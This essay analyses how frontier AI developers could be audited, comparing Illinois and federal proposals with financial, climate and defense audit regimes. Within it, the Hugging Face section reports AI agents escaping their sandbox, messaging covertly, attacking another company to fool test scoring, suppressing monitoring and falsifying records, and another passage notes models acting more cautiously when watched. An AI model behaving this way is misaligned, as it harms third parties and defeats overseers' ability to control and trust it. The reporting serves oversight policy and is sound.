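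A subtler kind of capture is more plausible, because both the Illinois act and the federal bill direct developers to base their frameworks on industry best practices, and the companies under audit set those practices. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei's September essay, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the rules.

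Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep the reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it would not require a developer to record, when it decides to release a model, who approved the release and what the tests had shown. Auditors of financial controls often found little documentation when they began in 2004, and an AI auditor in 2028 may likewise have to reconstruct a release decision from chat messages and memory.

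## Can an auditor vouch for a claim about AI risk?

An auditor can check much of what the Illinois act requires of AI developers, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, but cannot vouch for a statement that a model will never cause a catastrophe. Many claims about AI risk fall between those two.

### Which claims can an auditor check?

| Kind of claim | Familiar example | AI example | What an auditor can do |
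|---|---|---|---|
| A past quantity | Tonnes of greenhouse gas a company emitted | Computing power a company used to train a model | Recalculate it from records |
| A control that worked on a given date | At year-end, two people had to sign large payments | On December 31, only approved staff could copy the model's weights | Inspect the control and try to get around it |
| A procedure that staff followed | The factory held two fire drills | The company tested the model before releasing it | Compare dated records with the written procedure |
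| A test result | A dust reading from a chimney | The model's score on a test of biology knowledge | Repeat the test |
| A forecast | Storm losses over the next 30 years | The model does not pose a catastrophic risk | Check the data and reasoning behind it |

Even a past quantity can be harder to check in AI than in other industries. An auditor can check a bakery's emissions figure against gas bills from a utility with no stake in it, but a developer with its own data centers keeps its own training records. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically hard to account for all of a company's computing, and they expect auditors in less thorough audits to take the company's figures on trust.

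In most of the precedents, auditors do not vouch for forecasts. An auditor's opinion under Section 404(b) covers whether controls worked at year-end, not whether the company will avoid fraud next year. Climate laws either limit assurance to emissions figures or, as in the EU and Australia, have the auditor test only the reasoning behind a forecast.

AI test results can be harder to interpret than chimney readings. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or the model may have held back. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of behavior can therefore show that an ability is present but can't prove that a model has no hidden objective.

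### What must be in place before an auditor says yes

Auditors who check anything other than past financial accounts often work under an international standard called ISAE 3000. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) requires them to establish, before accepting a job, that they are independent and competent, that their conclusion will go into a written report, and that the claim meets the conditions below. The AI examples are illustrations.

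| Condition | AI claim that meets it | AI claim that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors can identify the subject and measure it consistently | Whether a test came before a release | Whether the company has a good safety culture |
| The criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable | "We test every new model before release" | "We test models as appropriate" |
| Readers can see the criteria | A threshold in a published framework | A threshold the company has redacted |
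| The auditor expects to get enough evidence | A claim backed by dated test logs | A claim that the model has no hidden abilities |
| The job has a rational purpose | A check of all the company's biological tests | A check of only the tests that went well |

Criteria are reliable if they lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results, and vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. Some promises that developers make now don't meet this standard. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's policy is to have outsiders evaluate models "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

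Neutrality is also a problem because developers write their own frameworks. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that a company designed for the purpose, as long as the result doesn't mislead readers. Under the standard, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose the criteria. People who might be harmed by a misused model have had little say in choosing any of the criteria.

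Sustainability auditors also needed help with these conditions, and South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, gave them guidance in *SAAEPS 1* (2018). For AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria that were detailed enough. Eight months later, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have nevertheless promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, with no date for finishing the work.

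An auditor who finds a condition missing must decline the job unless the law requires the auditor to take it. If the law does require it, the report can't claim to follow ISAE 3000. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't require any firm to accept. A cautious accounting firm could therefore turn down a developer with a vague framework, and the developer might hire a less cautious one.

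An auditor might also decline because of limited access. ISAE 3000 suggests that auditors ask the company to acknowledge their right to speak to anyone they need to, while the Illinois act grants access only to materials. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

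An auditor must also refuse a job if the company has limited it so much that no conclusion would be possible. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, which planned to place six evaluators in the company for four months. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research was complaining by early December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterization. Apollo isn't bound by ISAE 3000. An auditor bound by it could accept a job that narrow, but would have to consider whether the company was leaving out less flattering parts, and might have to tell readers that the conclusion covered only the part assessed.

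Lawmakers can't get around these conditions by asking for limited assurance instead of reasonable assurance. If the criteria or the subject are unsuitable for one level, they are unsuitable for the other. An auditor who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. The worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance readers need for the assurance to be meaningful, so limited assurance about a catastrophic risk may be close to worthless.

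### Auditing a claim about biological weapons

In an invented example, a developer announces that its new model "stayed below our threshold for help with biological weapons". The developer's framework calls for an experiment in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a weapon. Half use the model and half use only the internet. The model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. In March the company puts 60 people in each group. Six succeed without the model (10%) and nine with it (15%), an increase of 5 points.

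An auditor would need:

- the threshold and test plan, with proof that the company fixed them before it saw the results;
- a full list of test runs, which the auditor would compare with computing logs and payments to participants, in case the company ran the experiment twice and reported the better result;
- proof that the participants used the model the company released, and results for a version without safety filters, since some users will find ways around the filters;
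- the raw scores, so that a biologist of the auditor's choosing could re-mark a sample;
- evidence that the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and that the model had not practiced the task in training;
- interviews with the staff who designed and ran the experiment.

For limited assurance, the auditor would mostly question staff and look for inconsistencies in the company's report. The conclusion might read, "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the company misreported the March experiment." The auditor would probably not discover an unreported second run of the experiment.

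For reasonable assurance, the auditor would go through the logs, re-mark scores and confirm which model the participants had used. The auditor might then conclude, "In our opinion, the company ran the experiment its framework describes on the model it released, and the measured increase was 5 percentage points."

Neither conclusion shows that the model's real effect is below the threshold. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the results are consistent with anything from a 7-point fall to a 17-point rise. To be 95% confident that the true increase was under 10 points, the company would need about 235 people in each group, assuming the same success rates. The company's announcement is accurate if its framework defines the threshold by the measured result, but most readers would take it to mean that the real effect is below the threshold.

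Even a thorough audit would leave several important questions open. The harmless task may be a poor stand-in for the real one. A trained chemist might gain more from the model than a novice, and a group with six months might gain more than a person with a few days. Someone may later find better ways to prompt the model. The company may be using a more capable model internally, which the announcement doesn't cover. Nobody knows how many people would try to build such a weapon.

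### Models that recognize tests

The auditor would also have to consider whether the model had behaved normally during the experiment. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported giving models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average, according to Krywko. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behavior harder to spot. Seth and Sankarapu also cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use.

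Factory managers can also behave better on inspection day, so inspectors turn up unannounced. Chiodo wants auditors to do the same with a model, sampling its work when it doesn't expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is especially strong for biological weapons, because auditors need to know about the danger before anyone has used a model to help make them.

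An auditor could instead look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu describe experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would flag nearly all of them and about 10 honest answers, and an auditor could check those 20 or so by hand. But a probe learns from examples of deception that researchers already have, so it may miss an unfamiliar kind. Auditors would also need access to the model's weights, which current laws don't give them. Seth and Sankarapu don't think that methods for looking inside models are mature enough to settle these questions yet.

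### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell how much an auditor's conclusion is worth.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks; tests through the software connection customers use, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
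| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, records and staff | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model and decision | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

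The reasonable-assurance conclusion in the biological weapons example would require roughly an AAL-2 audit, in which auditors reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that they examined the model it released. Such an audit costs $1 million or more, which is at least as much as the largest fine Illinois can impose for a first violation, so avoiding the fine would not be reason enough to buy one. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

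In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4, which they compare to checking an arms-control treaty, in late 2027. Progress since then looks slower. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI, where they couldn't query the model they were investigating and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits as limited. Both went deeper than an AAL-1 audit would, but neither lasted the months that AAL-2 requires. For now, AAL-1 seems to be the only level that outsiders can deliver routinely.

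Charnock and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators the same continuous access as comparable employees, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised employee-like access. Such access would address Chiodo's complaint about documents, but he and Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar, worry that evaluators embedded in a company will come to identify with its staff. An existing voluntary standard for evaluators requires much less. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who built the systems.

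### Why findings go out of date

An audit of financial controls also describes a single date, but a company's payment procedures in February are usually much the same as they were in December. An AI product can change much faster. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change what a model does without changing the model itself, by editing its standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting it to new tools. If the developer in the example gives its model access to laboratory software in May, the March experiment no longer describes the product people are using.

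They propose that each conclusion should name the model version, safety settings and uses it covers, and should lapse when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor for changes in between. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new review. An annual audit like the one in Illinois suits the matters that change slowly, but a conclusion about a particular model's abilities may be out of date before the company publishes it.

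### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how a third party can check whether a developer follows its safety framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews.

The central step is turning broad promises into controls that a reviewer can test. Suppose a framework promises that the company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe, will stay accurate after release. The company could name two people to monitor the safety case, review possible threats every quarter and meet to discuss it after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls and reports any the company has neglected. Because few firms know both auditing and frontier AI, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing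 an accounting firm with one that tests models.

They describe a minimalist review and a comprehensive one, with a middle version between them.

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with subject experts |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes and public statements | Those, plus internal procedures, staff interviews and technical systems |
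| Method | Grades the framework as written | Tests a full set of controls |
| What the public sees | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company falls short | No delay to any release | Some releases wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The public would learn almost nothing from a minimalist review, but a company could still advertise it. The Illinois audit is better on timing and disclosure.

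Thorough reviews also carry risks. An insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a security flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data. A reviewer of an AI developer might come across model weights or details of how to build a weapon. Employees may also keep quiet out of loyalty, fear of retaliation or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement.

### Does auditing a weak framework help?

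A compliance review can certify only that a company followed its framework, even if the framework is weak. If the developer in the example had set its threshold at 50 points, a model that raised novices' success rate from 10% to 55% would have passed, and the auditor would have given the same clean conclusion. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking and give people a false sense of security.

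The usual proposal for dealing with this is an adequacy assessment, in which an assessor judges whether 10 points is low enough, whether novices are the right people to test, and whether the safeguards would work. The federal bill would require one from the largest developers. An expert would certainly object to a 50-point threshold. But an adequacy assessor needs criteria as much as a compliance auditor does, and under the bill's cost-benefit test two competent assessors could disagree about the same safeguards. An adequacy assessment is therefore closer to an expert's opinion than to assurance, and it is most useful if the assessor publishes the reasoning so that other experts can dispute it.

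It also depends on compliance checks, because an assessor learns little by approving safeguards on paper if the company doesn't use them. Compliance reviewers can also expose some of a framework's weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that are still too vague to assess, which would show readers how much of the framework a clean conclusion covers.

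## Which conditions led to audited disclosure, and which hold for AI?

Governments have adopted five large requirements for outside checks, covering banks' financial controls (1991), listed companies' financial controls (2002), EU sustainability reports (2022), California emissions figures (2023) and Pentagon contractors' cybersecurity (2024). The table compares them on eight conditions that might explain their adoption.

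| Condition | Requirements that had it | Requirements that lacked it | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public failure linked to false or missing disclosure | Banks, listed companies, Pentagon | EU, California | Disputed |
| Criteria already in use | Listed companies, California, Pentagon; EU in part | Banks | No, only each developer's own framework |
| Enough competent auditors | Banks, listed companies, EU, California | Pentagon | No |
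| An overseer for the auditors | Listed companies, EU, Pentagon | Banks, California | No, though a federal bill would create one |
| Liability for false statements | All five | None | Yes, but the fines are small |
| A firm basis in legislation | Banks, listed companies, EU, California | Pentagon | In Illinois, unless Congress overrides it |
| Users who act on the reports | All five | None | Few so far |
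| Bearable cost | Banks, California | Small listed companies, small contractors, mid-sized EU companies | Yes |

Liability and active users were the only conditions present in all five cases, and both are weak for AI. The Pentagon's program was the only one that started without enough auditors and the only one that rested on a department's own rules. It is also the only one whose outside checks the government has suspended outright. One case can't show which weakness mattered more, though officials blamed the shortage.

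Cost seems to have less effect on whether lawmakers adopt a requirement than on whether it lasts. Congress and the EU both required audits that smaller companies found hard to afford, and both later exempted those companies.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in a trigger?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

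Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on July 21.

No AI law required OpenAI to tell the public that its models had escaped their sandbox. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The Illinois act probably wouldn't have required a report either, because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would cover a loss of control even if nobody was injured.

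OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. A developer trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, because guarding the answers more closely would not have helped.

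METR's report also describes earlier warning signs. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to the same software store. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then investigated, replaced the store with a clean copy and approved new experiments on July 7. Agents were leaving messages again by July 8.

OpenAI chose which dates METR could study. It also excluded its own investigation and planned fixes, which an auditor of controls would have wanted to examine first. OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

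State attorneys general reacted faster than legislators. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take it up in September. The sponsors had introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the break-in did not prompt it, because they had already circulated a draft. No federal law had followed by early December, but that doesn't yet show that the incident failed to prompt one, since Congress took almost eight months after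 Enron's bankruptcy to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested agents under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

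OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, though a different way of counting could produce a far larger sum. The state is also seeking court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, and these probably matter more.

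The break-in was mainly a failure of control. OpenAI didn't know about the attack for a week, so it couldn't have disclosed it during that time. It told the public within about a day of finding out, whereas Equifax took six weeks. More disclosure rules would not have stopped the agents. Enron was different because the false accounts themselves caused investors' losses.

Bonta's claims about OpenAI's earlier assurances and the undisclosed incidents are the ones that concern disclosure and that an audit could address. An auditor who had tested in June whether agents could reach one another or the internet would have been checking a control, much as auditors do under Section 404(b), and might have found the weakness in the software store. These claims are still allegations, but if Bonta proves that OpenAI's assurances were false, supporters of AI audits will have the evidence of deception that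 California lacked when it defended its climate laws in court.

The Illinois legislature passed the first AI audit mandate in May without waiting for such evidence, and the governor signed it on July 6, two days before the agents set up the message board they used in the attack. The EU's sustainability directive also came without a scandal of this kind.

### Who could audit a frontier developer today?

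Nobody licenses AI auditors, so there is no official count of them. By December 2026, five private organizations had worked inside OpenAI or had agreed to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them as "embedded assessors", outsiders who work on the company's premises. The fifth, Redwood Research, contributed one person to METR's investigation.

| Organization | Work with OpenAI | What is known about money |
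|---|---|---|
| METR | Investigated the break-in; will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Takes no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free access to its models during the investigation |
| Redwood Research | Supplied one of the three investigators of the break-in | The investigator worked under contract to METR |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, testing whether models could covertly work against their developers | Also offers a monitoring product |
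| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Nonprofit |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models | Private company; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the pilots. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. If so, three or four groups are doing something close to an audit of OpenAI. None has yet published the kind of company-wide audit that Illinois will require. Government testing institutes in the US and Britain also have relevant staff, and the large accounting firms know how to run an audit but mostly lack the technical knowledge.

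This shortage is smaller than the Pentagon's, which had 633 certified assessors and 100,000 companies waiting. Apollo's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work on one kind of danger. If a full audit of a developer had to cover five subjects of that size, it would take ten person-years. If ten developers fell under the Illinois act, they would need about 100 full-time auditors. Training that many by 2028 is realistic, although the developers will want to hire many of the same people.

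Independence may be harder to supply than staff. METR acknowledged in its report that its investigators were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission shows that a company can influence even an investigator that refuses a fee, because the company can decide not to invite anyone next time.

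Philanthropy is the main alternative to fees. It already funds Fathom, a nonprofit that championed licensed private verifiers and says it accepts no corporate donations. But Fathom promotes audits and doesn't perform them, and donors may not want to pay for auditing some of the world's most valuable companies every year indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists jointly fund public assessments of auditors' work. They also want tiered, specialized certificates for auditors, in addition to an overseer like the PCAOB.

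Governments have not always set up a body to oversee auditors before requiring audits. The PCAOB started at the same time as the audits it was to inspect, and the bank audits of the 1990s went ahead without any such body, apparently with weak results. Illinois is on course to have AI audits without one too.

### Can employees talk freely to auditors?

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

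Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

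The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. An employee could wrongly pass company secrets to an outsider, and a good motive wouldn't excuse it. But employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so even a justified dismissal could make staff say less. A financial auditor who learned that a client had fired the audit team's main contact over his dealings with the team would have to ask whether management was restricting the audit, and could refuse to give an opinion.

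The terms OpenAI announced in November don't remove this worry. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

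Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Mowshowitz notes, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Financial auditors collect similar signed statements from management, but use them to supplement what they learn from staff and records. Apollo's right to explain its limits is still an improvement, because readers can see where evidence is missing.

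Past audit laws did more than the AI laws do to help auditors get honest information from a company's staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it illegal for officers to mislead or coerce an auditor. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. The Illinois act gives auditors access to materials but no express right to interview anyone. Legislators could close this gap more easily than any other between AI and financial auditing.

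### Penalties, legal footing, readers and cost

Signing a false statement can lead to prison in finance and to triple damages in defense contracting. The Illinois act caps its fines at low levels and sets no penalty for a careless auditor. General laws fill some of the gap, as in Bonta's suit. Securities law would fill more of it if OpenAI and Anthropic complete the stock listings they had filed for by June 2026, because shareholders could then sue over misleading safety claims that affected the share price.

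Because the Illinois requirement is legislation, an agency can't drop it by a vote, as the SEC dropped its climate rule. Congress could still override it, and it could face a constitutional challenge. In November the Ninth Circuit let California compel emissions figures but paused a law that made companies predict their climate risks. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Illinois, but if judges there reasoned the same way, the audit would be easier to defend than the rest of the act. An auditor reports whether the developer did what it promised, while the framework has to address catastrophes that haven't happened.

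Under the earlier requirements, reports always went to someone with some power over the company. Bank regulators could intervene, investors could sell and the Pentagon could refuse to buy. The Illinois reports will go to the public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general in redacted form, and none of them would have an obvious next step after a finding that a framework is weak. Insurers and large customers might become readers with more power, and an insurer that had to cover a catastrophe would have a strong reason to read the audit. However, some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit coverage.

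Attorneys general are already reading what developers publish. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone). AI developers now have a recent example of a company's disclosure being used against it, as managers feared in 1979, although a developer that disclosed nothing would face other trouble if the facts came out later.

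Of the conditions that led to audited disclosure, affordable cost is the one AI meets best. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold, a far lighter burden than audits of financial controls put on small companies. Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks* puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. Developers are more likely to object to delay than to the auditor's fee, since waiting a few weeks to release a model could cost them far more.

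### Where AI differs

The small number of AI developers makes audits easier to staff but makes it harder to keep auditors independent. Enron's fees were under 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still yielded to pressure from Enron. An AI auditor with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its business by offending one of them. If one of the few qualified audit firms withdrew, a regulator could also easily find no other firm willing to replace it.

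Sarbanes-Oxley reached nearly all the companies it was meant for through the stock exchanges, but several leading AI developers aren't publicly listed. An equivalent rule would cover Google and Meta but miss OpenAI and Anthropic until they go public. State AI laws avoid this problem by basing their thresholds on computing power and revenue.

Listing would also do little about harm to outsiders. Hugging Face had not invested in OpenAI or supplied it with test material for this exercise, but the intruders still reached five of Hugging Face's customer datasets. If OpenAI had been listed, the SEC's cybersecurity rule would have required it to report the incident only if it was material to OpenAI's shareholders. Investors may care about lawsuits and reputation, but they bear only part of the damage, as with the factory that pollutes a river.

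Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. METR quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. An outside check can therefore still work when some evidence is secret, though readers had to rely on METR's word about what was removed. Material about biological weapons would need much heavier redaction.

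Models change faster than accounting controls, and the most dangerous ones may never reach customers. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an audit limited to public products would not have covered that model.

Evidence from AI agents is also less dependable than a company's ledger, because the agents can alter it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The examples were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that some agents had later succeeded in changing their records. METR analyzed the transcripts using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, so it had to consider whether its assistants might side with the subject, which earlier auditors did not. It noticed no deliberate deception by these agents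 but wasn't confident it would have detected any.

### Do five cases prove anything?

The five cases in the table are too few to separate the effects of eight yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 256 ways. The cases also aren't independent, since Congress modeled Section 404 on the 1991 bank law. And because governments adopted outside checks in all five, some conditions that look like causes may have been just as common where governments didn't adopt them.

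No single condition seems to have been sufficient for audited disclosure. The bribery scandals of the 1970s and the business failures of the early 1980s didn't lead to audited reports on controls, so a scandal isn't enough. By 1993, criteria for judging controls existed and accountants wanted the audit work, but the SEC still declined to require the audits. The data breaches at Yahoo and Equifax led to a disclosure rule that didn't require an audit.

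A few cases can show that a condition isn't necessary. The EU, California and Illinois adopted outside checks without a scandal. Congress required bank audits before COSO had published its criteria, although COSO published them in time for the first reports. We can't tell from these cases how much more likely an audit requirement becomes when a condition is present.

The better evidence comes from within individual cases. Researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random and had other people repeat their readings, which showed, without relying on a theory of legislation, that who picks and pays an auditor can matter. The Pentagon's shortage of assessors can be seen by dividing the number of companies by the number of assessors. Both findings would hold even if the five requirements were a badly chosen sample, though applying the findings to AI still takes some judgment.

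Comparing AI with other industries might lead to a different conclusion. Brundage and colleagues note that consumer products and food supply chains already get more rigorous outside checks than AI does. Governments run some of those checks themselves, which leads to the most serious objection to using financial audits as the model for AI.

### Would government inspectors suit AI better?

Government inspectors would probably do some of the work better than auditors hired by the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at US nuclear power plants and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. A plant can't replace an inspector it dislikes or decide which rooms the inspector can enter. The same approach suits AI in some ways, because there are only a few developers, their secrets may call for security clearances, and their systems could harm people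 who aren't their customers.

An inspectorate would also be affordable. Two hundred inspectors for ten developers, at $500,000 each including overheads, would cost $100 million a year, less than a third of the PCAOB's planned 2027 budget. Civil service pay would make it hard to hire people whom the developers also want, but the PCAOB, as a government-supervised nonprofit, can set its own pay with the SEC's approval.

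The argument is strongest for investigating incidents. After an air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence even if the airline objects, and courts can't admit its conclusions in suits for damages. METR had to negotiate its access to OpenAI and worry about being invited back. METR thinks thorough investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legal power could guarantee that access.

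The case for using government staff is weaker for routine yearly audits. After thrifts and banks inspected by federal and state examiners collapsed in the 1980s, Congress added private audits to government inspection. Regulators in Gujarat had the power to close plants and mostly used it against the worst polluters. Government inspectors don't depend on companies for fees, but they may depend on politicians, and governments have their own interest in AI because they buy it and want their countries to lead in it. The SEC pushed out the PCAOB's chair in 2025 and appointed a new chairman and three other new members in January 2026. The leaders of an AI inspectorate could be replaced in the same way.

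Fathom argues for competing private verifiers because testing methods change too fast for lawmakers to write them into statutes, and because the government could revoke the license of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. But it also wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government more ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. Supporters of private verifiers therefore accept a large role for the state. The disagreement is mostly over who does the testing, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that private firms can do it honestly if someone other than the company being tested chooses them, pays them and repeats some of their work.
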